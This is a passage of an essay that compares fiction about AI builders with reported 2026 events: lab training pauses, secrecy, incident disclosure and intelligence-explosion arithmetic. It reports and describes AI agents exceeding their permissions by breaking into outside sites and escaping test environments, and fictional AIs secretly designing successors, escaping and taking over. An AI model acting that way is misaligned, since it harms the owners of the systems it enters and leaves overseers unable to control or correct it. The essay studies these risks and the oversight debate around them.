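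| Its successor | Agent-5, which Agent-4 secretly designs to serve Agent-4 | Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read |
| The race | DeepCent falls three months behind, and the President turns down a Chinese offer to pause | DeepCent catches up, and the President gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of five American rivals |
| The outcome | American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal, and their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030 | People keep control, but a committee of executives and officials directs the most powerful AI |

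China's offer undermines the argument that won the vote. In October the opponents of a pause said China was too close behind for OpenBrain to stop, and they dismissed a treaty as unlikely. In the version where they win, China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings, offers unprecedented concessions in November in return for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders respond by asking the President why they should stop when they are winning.

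The builders go on in the hopeful version too, because the President decides to race again once OpenBrain has regained the lead. In April 2028 OpenBrain has a vastly superhuman model whose safety tests are mostly the work of other AIs. Some of the staff beg for more time to check it, but are refused because DeepCent is close behind. This time the AI turns out to be on their side, but the staff couldn't be sure of that when they went ahead.

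Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the racing ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added a second to show how people might keep control from the same starting point. They prefer the second ending's vote to slow down but do not recommend the rest of it. Their later *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) changes the race by giving OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind, which the group considered closer to the real industry at the start of 2026. By July the group was proposing to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

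### The pauses and appeals of 2026

That summer OpenAI also faced a decision, and it had firmer evidence than the fictional committee. In July, AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. OpenAI also had early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's safety rules.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause applied to models intended for release and covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards. The largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones tested the new safeguards. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays,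 and estimated that the extra monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by 20%. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, in *Axios* (2026), Anthropic also suspended some hacking tests and riskier training environments in August after its own models took unauthorised actions, and later restarted most of the training.

Sam Altman said the August pause kept a promise to step in when a model's abilities exceeded the company's means of keeping it safe. He also called for common standards across the industry, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. A company that slows down alone can't stop others from speeding up, and the trade site PYMNTS headlined its report *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

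Employees had already made the same point on 28 July, when more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message. They also describe the usual objection, which decided the vote in *AI 2027*, that America couldn't be sure China was slowing down too and would therefore have to race.

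On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. He was careful to say that this did not mean halting training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), an Associated Press story, sets out his three steps:

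- Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, including desks, badges and laptops.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards, with waivers from the US government where competition law would forbid it.
- Democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies do not speed up while American companies slow down.

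Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed the industry should slow down and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

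Eight days later OpenAI paused training again, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), says the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and testing of the company's most capable models, after one of them had gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, it ran without a live internet connection. OpenAI also built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

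There is less evidence of an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei's second and third steps depended on governments, and that same weekend President Trump was blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, less than a month after announcing the pause that Astra had helped cause, and by December it was selling GPT-6.2. Amodei had suggested an international speed limit on AI that improves AI, but Anthropic's business plan, as thezvi reads it, depends on AI improving AI.

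Still, OpenAI twice stopped work on its most valuable product because of what its models had done. Few stories include such a pause. Fictional builders tend either to carry on or, like Dyson, to blow up the lab, perhaps because two weeks of security upgrades offer little drama. The pauses also count against the fear that any delay lets a rival win, since thezvi judged that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI during the quarter when OpenAI paused. But the announced stoppages lasted less than a month in total, so they are little evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

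### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics have long suspected that such warnings are a form of advertising. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This is alarming, but investors can also take it as a sign of how powerful the technology is. The Business Times adds that the warnings let companies present themselves as the technology's best guardians. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

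The timing gave critics another argument. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that Altman was discussing a joint pause with rivals just as OpenAI ran short of computing power. Astra was so popular that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position gives up less by training more slowly, because it can use the chips to serve customers. If Anthropic really was falling behind, it had a different reason to welcome a slowdown. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors similarly start demanding rules to slow it down when they realise that they can't keep up.

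An agreement between competitors to slow product development is also the kind that competition law exists to prevent. The Business Times said it was unclear whether the authorities would allow one.

Some of this is persuasive, but it doesn't explain everything. Astra's popularity can't explain the August pause, because the model was not yet on sale. Even if Anthropic wanted relief from a stronger rival, that doesn't explain why the rival agreed. Inviting outsiders to inspect training and report incidents is a risky way to protect a share price, unless the company is fairly confident about what they will find.

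The most alarming warnings also came from people who were leaving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left the industry that September and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many of his former colleagues felt trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Busman does not have the excuse that someone worse would replace him, because R.U.R. has no competitor.

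The companies' best defence is that none of them can credibly slow down alone. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company acting alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, which is why the laboratories wanted the government to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The argument is sound, but a company with no intention of slowing down could also make it. A company's independent actions are therefore better evidence of its motives than what it asks of other companies. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's offer to evaluators are some evidence of good faith, while the endorsements of 12 September add little.

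Other critics thought the companies were offering too little. The Russian news site The Insider reported in *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* that Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a week before OpenAI announced its August pause, demanding that they stop developing AI. None of Amodei's three steps would stop development.

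### *Artificial* and the real OpenAI

Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* is a drama about OpenAI, with Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman. It premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 but had not reached cinemas by 5 December. Heath (2026), in *New 'Artificial' trailer*, gives Christmas Day as the American release date. Eastern Eye's *Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' about Sam Altman and OpenAI praised* gives 22 January 2027, which may be the British date.

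*Artificial* leads up to five days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. According to ScreenAnarchy's festival review, *New York 2026 Review* (2026), its central figure is Ilya Sutskever, the scientist who co-founded the company. He wants to develop AI faster than anyone around him does, which draws him to Altman, an entrepreneur looking for an opportunity nobody else has spotted. Later he becomes just as preoccupied with the catastrophe his work may cause. The reviewer reads the film as arguing that the danger of AI comes from the moral failures of its makers. If that reading is right, the film has more in common with *Frankenstein* than with Busman's defence of the order book, even though its subject is a company with investors and rivals.

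Money did affect the film's history. Amazon financed it for $40 million, then announced in June 2026 that it would not distribute it, according to indy100's *First reactions to 'Artificial' starring Andrew Garfield as OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Amazon had become a major investor in OpenAI a few months earlier. It gave no specific reason for the decision, saying only that a different studio would serve the film better. The independent distributor Neon took the film on.

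## Secrecy around the project

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it complained that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. A laboratory can keep secrets from the public, from governments and rivals, or from the people who are supposed to supervise it. It can also hide different things, and four of them need separating:

- that the project exists;
- what the system can do;
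- how its builders made it;
- what has gone wrong.

Builders can hide one part of a project and be open about the rest. In *Avogadro Corp*, everyone involved knows that David Ryan is working on an email program, and he hides only the instruction he gave it. In *Terminator 2*, Cyberdyne won't tell even Miles Dyson where the chip he is working on came from. In *2001*, the two astronauts who work with HAL don't know the real purpose of their mission. In a story by Max Tegmark and another by Max Harms, the builders hide nearly everything.

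### The Omega Team

Tegmark's "The Tale of the Omega Team" opens *Life 3.0* and is online as Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The Omegas, a research group inside a technology company, are about to launch Prometheus, an AI that specialises in programming other AIs. Their colleagues think of them as likeable dreamers who are decades away from a general AI, and the Omegas encourage this belief. The chief executive picked every member of the team and has warned them that a government might kidnap them to stop the project or steal the code.

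The Omegas start at nine on a Friday morning, having told their families they are on a company retreat. Prometheus redesigns itself several times that day. By nightfall the team has put it to work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs such as transcribing recordings. Customers there never meet the workers, and the Omegas have spent months opening thousands of accounts under invented names. Prometheus writes a separate program for each kind of job. The team runs these programs on computers rented from Amazon and earns more than $2 for every dollar of rent.

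Customers pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the money on more computers, so their investment doubles three times a day. Tegmark correctly gives the return as 9% an hour. He doesn't give the starting sum, but about $18,000 on Friday night would produce a profit of $1 million during the second day. The team stops expanding at $1 million a day to avoid attention. It no longer has to ask the company's finance chief for money or explain what it is for.

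The $1 million a day is harder to believe than the growth rate. Tegmark says tens of thousands of people work on the site, so the false accounts would take $10 to $100 a day for each real worker. People who live on small online jobs would probably notice that much work disappearing.

The Omegas then look for something bigger to sell. They estimate that computer games could turn $1 million into $250 million in about eight days. But a game needs full access to the customer's computer, and the team's security specialist warns that Prometheus might use one to escape. A curious player might also analyze the code and discover that an AI wrote it. The team settles on animated films, partly because they won't raise questions about who the actors are.

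To explain where the films come from, the Omegas set up a media company with no visible connection to themselves. It claims to buy from independent producers in places such as Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Siberia, where few journalists will go to check. The local staff do only marketing and administration, and tell visitors that the production team works elsewhere. After three months the company takes in more than $100 million a day.

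Some outsiders guess that an AI is responsible. The Omegas answer with hired spokespeople and real screenwriters, none of whom have heard of Prometheus. They also build computing centres around the world through shell companies and tell the neighbours that these are green data centres. The people who run the centres think they are selling ordinary computing services. Engineers who develop new hardware from Prometheus's reports believe that colleagues at another site did the research.

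Over the following years the Omegas buy up news channels, choose political candidates and turn their charity into something close to a world government. Tegmark ends by asking what they plan to do with it, but does not answer.

At almost every step, the Omegas avoid asking someone who could have refused. The finance chief could have turned down the budget, a regulator could have asked about the shell companies, and voters could have rejected candidates that an AI had selected. Most people in the story say their lives are improving, so they might have agreed to the plan, but only the Omegas know enough to judge it. Tegmark's story also depends on every Omega staying loyal for several years, during which none of them has second thoughts, quarrels with the chief executive or tells a friend.

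### *Red Heart*

In Harms's novel *Red Heart*, Chen Bai, who left China years ago, returns as a CIA spy and joins a secret government laboratory in the mountains of Guizhou. He works there as an alignment expert, responsible for an AI's values. The laboratory has built Yunna, the first AI with general abilities like a person's. Bai expected a weapon, but Yunna seems to offer a way to peace. He comes to fear that both governments see it only as a tool, and he has to decide whether to side with China, the United States or Yunna.

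The staff live in flats built for the project and work most of their waking hours. Bai has no contact with family or friends and is careful about everything he says. The staff are so obedient that anyone with doubts has little chance of finding out whether others share them. The only outsider who could check the laboratory's work is a spy whose employers want the machine for themselves.

Yunna, by contrast, is not allowed to keep secrets. Harms makes it corrigible, which means roughly that it is willing to let a chosen person, its principal, understand and change it. When Bai says something embarrassing and asks Yunna not to tell the principal, Yunna answers that it will report both the remark and his attempt to hide it. This is a good safeguard against a deceptive machine, but it does nothing to stop a principal from deceiving everyone else. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2025) thought the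 novel dealt too briefly with the question of whom such an AI should obey. Harms implies, without much argument, that it may be impossible to give many people influence over the leading AI.

Readers who work on AI mostly found *Red Heart* (2025) believable. One safety researcher, a friend of Harms, recognised the whiteboard sessions and rows of monitors from everyday work and had no complaints about the science, but wanted more on how the laboratory got from a chatbot to Yunna. In advance praise on the book's NetGalley page, Xerxes Dotiwalla, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the treatment of alignment and geopolitics realistic, though publishers print only favourable quotations.

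Another reviewer could not see how anyone would make an AI corrigible with methods like today's. Bayesian Investor accepted that a secret project might get ahead by applying many small efficiencies with unusual care, and compared such a project to the Chinese company DeepSeek. But he thought it would also need a real advance, such as a way for the AI to keep learning. He also complained that the characters talk about rapid progress without showing much of it.

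Harms, an alignment researcher, says in *Red Heart is Now Available*, posted under the name Raelifin, that he worked current theory into the novel, including some of his own. His reviewers' approval is therefore good evidence that he describes the technical work as people in the field understand it. It is much weaker evidence that he describes secret Chinese laboratories accurately, since none of the reviewers say they have worked in one.

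### Whether a project could stay hidden today

A laboratory as large as today's leading ones would be very hard to conceal. A site like Colossus 2 needs its own power plant or a very large grid connection, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. Epoch AI studies such sites using satellite images and building permits. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so an order for hundreds of thousands of them would also attract notice.

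The Omegas hide only what the computers in their buildings are doing, which is much easier than hiding the buildings. A satellite image can show how much cooling a site has, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company that already has large data centres and millions of customers can start a secret project without putting up a new building, while a newcomer would first have to explain why it was building one.

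A government has more ways to keep people quiet, but it still has to guard against foreign spies. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at a time and stayed hidden from the public until 1945, but Soviet spies inside it sent home details of the bomb. In *Red Heart*, the CIA similarly knows about the laboratory before Bai arrives. If a method appeared that needed far less computing power, as Harms hints, a secret laboratory would become much more plausible.

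Real companies do keep individual models secret, usually for a short time. Anthropic's staff had wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public found out about the model a month later, on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured online data store. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that close to 3,000 files were open to anyone. Days later, the company accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

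OpenAI revealed an unreleased model for a more serious reason, the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company said that a system more powerful than those on sale had carried out most of it, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Outsiders have no reliable way to count such models. They learn about one when a company announces it, someone leaks it, or it does something the company has to explain.

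### Restricting a model without hiding it

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It also published a *System Card* (2026) of more than 240 pages, which covers hacking tests, weapons risks and cases in which early versions of the model behaved badly. The company had never before published such a document for a model it was not putting on general sale. The Omegas, by contrast, sell what Prometheus makes but deny that Prometheus exists.

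Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Its *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also received the model. They could use it only for security work, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. The developer Simon Willison, who was not among the chosen partners, thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

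The best argument for secrecy about a capable system is probably that a model able to find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers will find them for criminals as readily as for Microsoft, and a successful attack can't be undone. A short delay helps defenders and inconveniences most other people only slightly.

The decision was still Anthropic's alone. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction, so the company could have sold the model or given it to different partners. Organisations left off the list had to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software they used. Government bodies and other outside groups tested the model, but most readers of those 240 pages could not check their contents.

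Anthropic intended the restriction to be temporary. It planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model, then release systems as strong as the restricted one. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

### How the models are made

The same document gives much less detail about how Anthropic made Mythos Preview. It describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Such limited disclosure has been normal for years. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report left out the model's size, data and training details, citing competition and safety.

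Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure this kind of secrecy with an index of 100 things a company could disclose about its main model and how it handles that model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest so far, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

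The change is smaller than the fall in the average suggests. The researchers made several of the questions harder and added four companies, all of which scored below the average. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Despite the gaps in its report, GPT-4 scored 48 in the first edition, when the average was 37, according to Fortune (2023).

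Training data and computing power are among the things AI companies disclose least. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design. Stanford's broader AI Index for 2026 still relied on these scores, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), and found that companies rarely share their training code. Companies publish far more about how well their models do in tests, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

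A company can publish a model's weights without explaining how it made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable downloadable models and found that none came with full information about its data. Mozilla also estimated that such models match the abilities of closed models about four months later. If so, keeping a method secret protects a lead for only months.

Developers usually keep methods and weights secret to prevent theft, which is a good reason. A thief who copied the weights would have a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and could remove its safeguards. But a company can protect its weights and still publish a list of its main data sources, so it may have other reasons for withholding the list. Many owners of the data want to be paid, for example. Developers became more secretive both to stay ahead of competitors and to avoid legal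 liability, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

The EU's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. By March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Blankvoort and colleagues assessed the five summaries they could find, mostly from small open projects, and found all of them good enough except one from Microsoft.

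Information kept from the public can still be exposed to intruders. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems with the help of an Anthropic model, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them*. OpenAI's security chief apologised to them, and the company paid them $6,500. Other researchers found flaws that exposed staff messages. Flaws like these might have let a spy like Bai get information without taking the job.

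### When people hear about failures

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their AI agents had got into outside systems. OpenAI's cases are the best documented, and they show how much the delays before disclosure varied.

| What happened | When OpenAI knew | When others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Models under test reached the internet; models later broke into Hugging Face | Late May for the internet access | July for the break-in, August for the earlier warning signs |
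| Agents filled a disused German wiki with posts | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| An agent got into an Australian health statistics site in June | August | 10 September for the agency, 24 September for the public |
| A model in training contacted an outside chatbot | September, less than a week before publication | 25 September, from OpenAI |

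The Australian case caused the most anger. OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the agent first got in, using a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). The company told ITPro that it had needed the time since August to validate and investigate the facts (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

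Security specialists often keep a flaw quiet until it is fixed, because an earlier announcement would tell attackers where to look. OpenAI's reporting rules, published on 16 September, allow for this by putting cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". That can justify a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the victim, who can only start repairs after hearing about the break-in.

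When a laboratory stays silent about a problem, other laboratories also can't learn from it. OpenAI's staff saw in May that models could get out of their test environment, and the company later admitted that it could have reacted sooner. If it had told its rivals, they could have checked their own test environments that month.

The public learned about the wiki incident from outsiders. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and acknowledged that it had not made it public. Outsiders can fairly easily trace agents that leave thousands of posts on an open website, but they have nothing to find when a failure stays on a company's own computers.

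By late September OpenAI was publishing faster. Doan noted in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that it reported the chatbot incident within a week of discovering it. OpenAI had more known incidents that year than any other company, but the published cases are a poor basis for ranking laboratories, because a company that investigates thoroughly and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

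The law does not require much more. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that an invasion of a disused wiki fits neither category well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like those at OpenAI. He wanted legislators to extend the laws because a company can drop a voluntary rule whenever it likes.

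### Employees who speak up

If outsiders can't see into a laboratory and the law doesn't require it to report, the public depends on its employees to reveal what it is doing. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo forces the government to set up its Oversight Committee. The Omegas' chief executive avoids leaks by choosing a few people who all agree with him, which a company with thousands of employees could hardly do.

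Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

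OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) forbids retaliation against staff who report a problem in good faith and lets them report anonymously. California's act also protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. These rules matter to someone who is afraid of losing a job, but the two employees' problem was that they had already spoken up and their superiors did nothing.

The employees eventually talked to The New York Times, which did not name them because they had no permission to speak. Its reporters also saw the emails, so the story doesn't rely on the employees' memory alone. The paper published it on 29 September, about two months after the break-in became public.

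## Sudden gains in capability

In many of these stories, the builders more or less understand their system when they go home, and return to find it can do things nobody planned for. Writers differ widely on how long this takes and what causes it.

In *Terminator 2*, the Terminator tells Sarah Connor that Skynet takes charge of American strategic defence on 4 August 1997 and begins to learn "at a geometric rate". It becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it launches the missiles. A geometric rate means multiplying by the same factor in equal stretches of time, but the Terminator doesn't specify the factor or the interval. Over 25 days, Skynet's abilities would have grown about twelvefold if they doubled every week, and more than 33 millionfold if they doubled every day. Self-awareness gives Skynet a motive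 more than an ability, since the military had already given it control of the missiles.

Vernor Vinge, a novelist, mathematician and computer scientist, described a slower gain in the prologue to *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In his galaxy, the outermost region permits minds far greater than any that can exist nearer the centre. A human expedition sets up a laboratory just inside that region, beside an archive billions of years old, and follows the instructions it finds there. The staff build a computer network, keep adding to it, and for about a year see nothing wrong. Then the network overtakes them almost without their noticing. The last stage takes days, but the mind is speeding up, so it experiences each new hour as longer than all the time before it. The archive's instructions rebuild an ancient mind, so the expedition skips the research needed to invent one, much as Miles Dyson did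 with his chip from the future.

In Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022), a researcher at a fictional technology giant is testing software that searches for better learning algorithms. A reviewer of his paper wants more runs, so he starts one. At three in the morning, the model suddenly finds a new way to solve a whole class of problems. Nobody is watching the charts, which would show only a small bump anyway because they average over a huge range of tasks. The model then escapes, and over the following days it becomes more capable by spreading to other people's computers.

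Gwern links many of the steps in his story to real research. The overnight leap resembles an effect that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had just described in *Grokking*. Their small networks, trained on arithmetic puzzles, memorised the training examples, failed on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly began to solve the new ones too. This makes the leap conceivable, but each network learned only one puzzle, so the experiment is weak evidence that a large model could gain many abilities at once.

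### Good's argument

The best-known argument for a runaway gain predates all of these stories. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

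Good found it odd that people so rarely made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Writers and filmmakers also drew on his ideas. Stanley Kubrick consulted him for *2001*, and Tegmark's story about the Omegas appeared online as "The Last Invention of Man". Vinge quoted Good in a 1993 essay on what he called the technological singularity, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

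Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His definition guarantees that the machine is better than people at designing machines, but not that the next machine will be much better than the first or arrive any sooner. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, the second manages an improvement of 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

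An intelligence explosion requires each gain in ability to make further gains easier by at least as much as they are becoming harder to find. Good did not state this premise, which economists would describe as an assumption about returns to effort.

### A toy model

A simple equation makes the premise explicit. Let *I* stand for an AI's capability, and suppose that the AI does the research that improves it:

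dI/dt = k·Iᵃ

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant *k* sets the general pace, and the exponent *a* measures how strongly greater capability speeds up further improvement, after allowing for the easy improvements being made first. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year.

| Value of *a* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a hundredfold gain |
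|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes about 41% longer | 4.3 years | 18 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | Takes about 29% less time | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |

The middle row shows Skynet's geometric rate. In the top row, the AI keeps improving itself forever, but going from tenfold to hundredfold capability takes nearly 14 years. In the bottom row, the same step takes about five months, and capability becomes infinite after exactly two years. No real system can reach infinite capability, so something missing from the equation would have to limit its growth before then.

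It would be hard to tell from early measurements which row applies. After six months, capability is 1.56 in the top row, 1.65 in the middle and 1.78 in the bottom. Real AI tests are noisy enough to hide differences of that size, which helps explain why well-informed people can look at the same data and expect very different outcomes.

This is only a toy model. Capability has no natural unit, and *k* is not really a constant, since it depends on chips, electricity, data and the time that experiments take. People mainly disagree about the value of *a* and about these bottlenecks, especially computing power. If a team spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, doing everything else instantly would only double its speed. But a better researcher may need fewer experiments to learn the same thing, which would ease the bottleneck.

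### The multiplier in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, uses a research multiplier to track how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take, but it covers only progress from better algorithms, not gains from using more chips.

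| Date in the story | Multiplier | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 helps staff with coding |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best engineers but is weaker at choosing experiments |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 codes better than any person |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most of the human researchers can no longer contribute |
| August 2027 | 25 | The White House grasps that AI is doing most of the research |
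| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any person |

The multiplier takes most of 2026 to double from 1.5 to 3, but between March and September 2027 it doubles about every seven weeks. In the version where the company races ahead, superintelligence arrives that December, nine months after the superhuman coder.

In June 2027, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in 30 days as it would have made in 300 days without AI, which the story rounds up to a year. Its stock of chips still grows at the ordinary speed, so computing power contributes only 30 days' worth of progress. Algorithms and computing power normally contribute about equally, so averaging the two gives 165 days, or about five and a half months, of ordinary progress in June. The story puts the overall speed-up at about fivefold. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3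 and 25% for their experiments. Research would still slow by half without people.

Part of the rise comes from a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. Engineers give a model far more time than usual to work on a problem, or run many copies in parallel, and keep the best answers. They then train a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached a superhuman level at Go this way. A game of Go has a clear winner, but testing a research idea may take months, so the story also needs AI that can judge work without a clear right answer.

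In the scenario, bottlenecks limit how much AI labour speeds up research. In March, Agent-3 provides the labour of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but this only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that overall progress roughly doubles. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at roughly 50 times human speed, but they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

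The gains in *AI 2027* also slow down eventually. *AI 2027* supposes that the cost of training a model like GPT-4 normally halves every year, and that AI then makes research 100 times faster. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the improvements ran out. Training would become between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper within a few weeks, after which progress would level off. In the toy model, *a* is high for a while and then drops.

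*AI 2027* presents 2027 as the single most likely year, though its writers' middle estimates were somewhat later, and they thought the climb in capability could plausibly go about five times faster or slower. They did not claim that its month-by-month timeline was a firm prediction.

### How the scenario has scored

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the group's own scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of practical programming by the middle of 2025, for example, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at an annual rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

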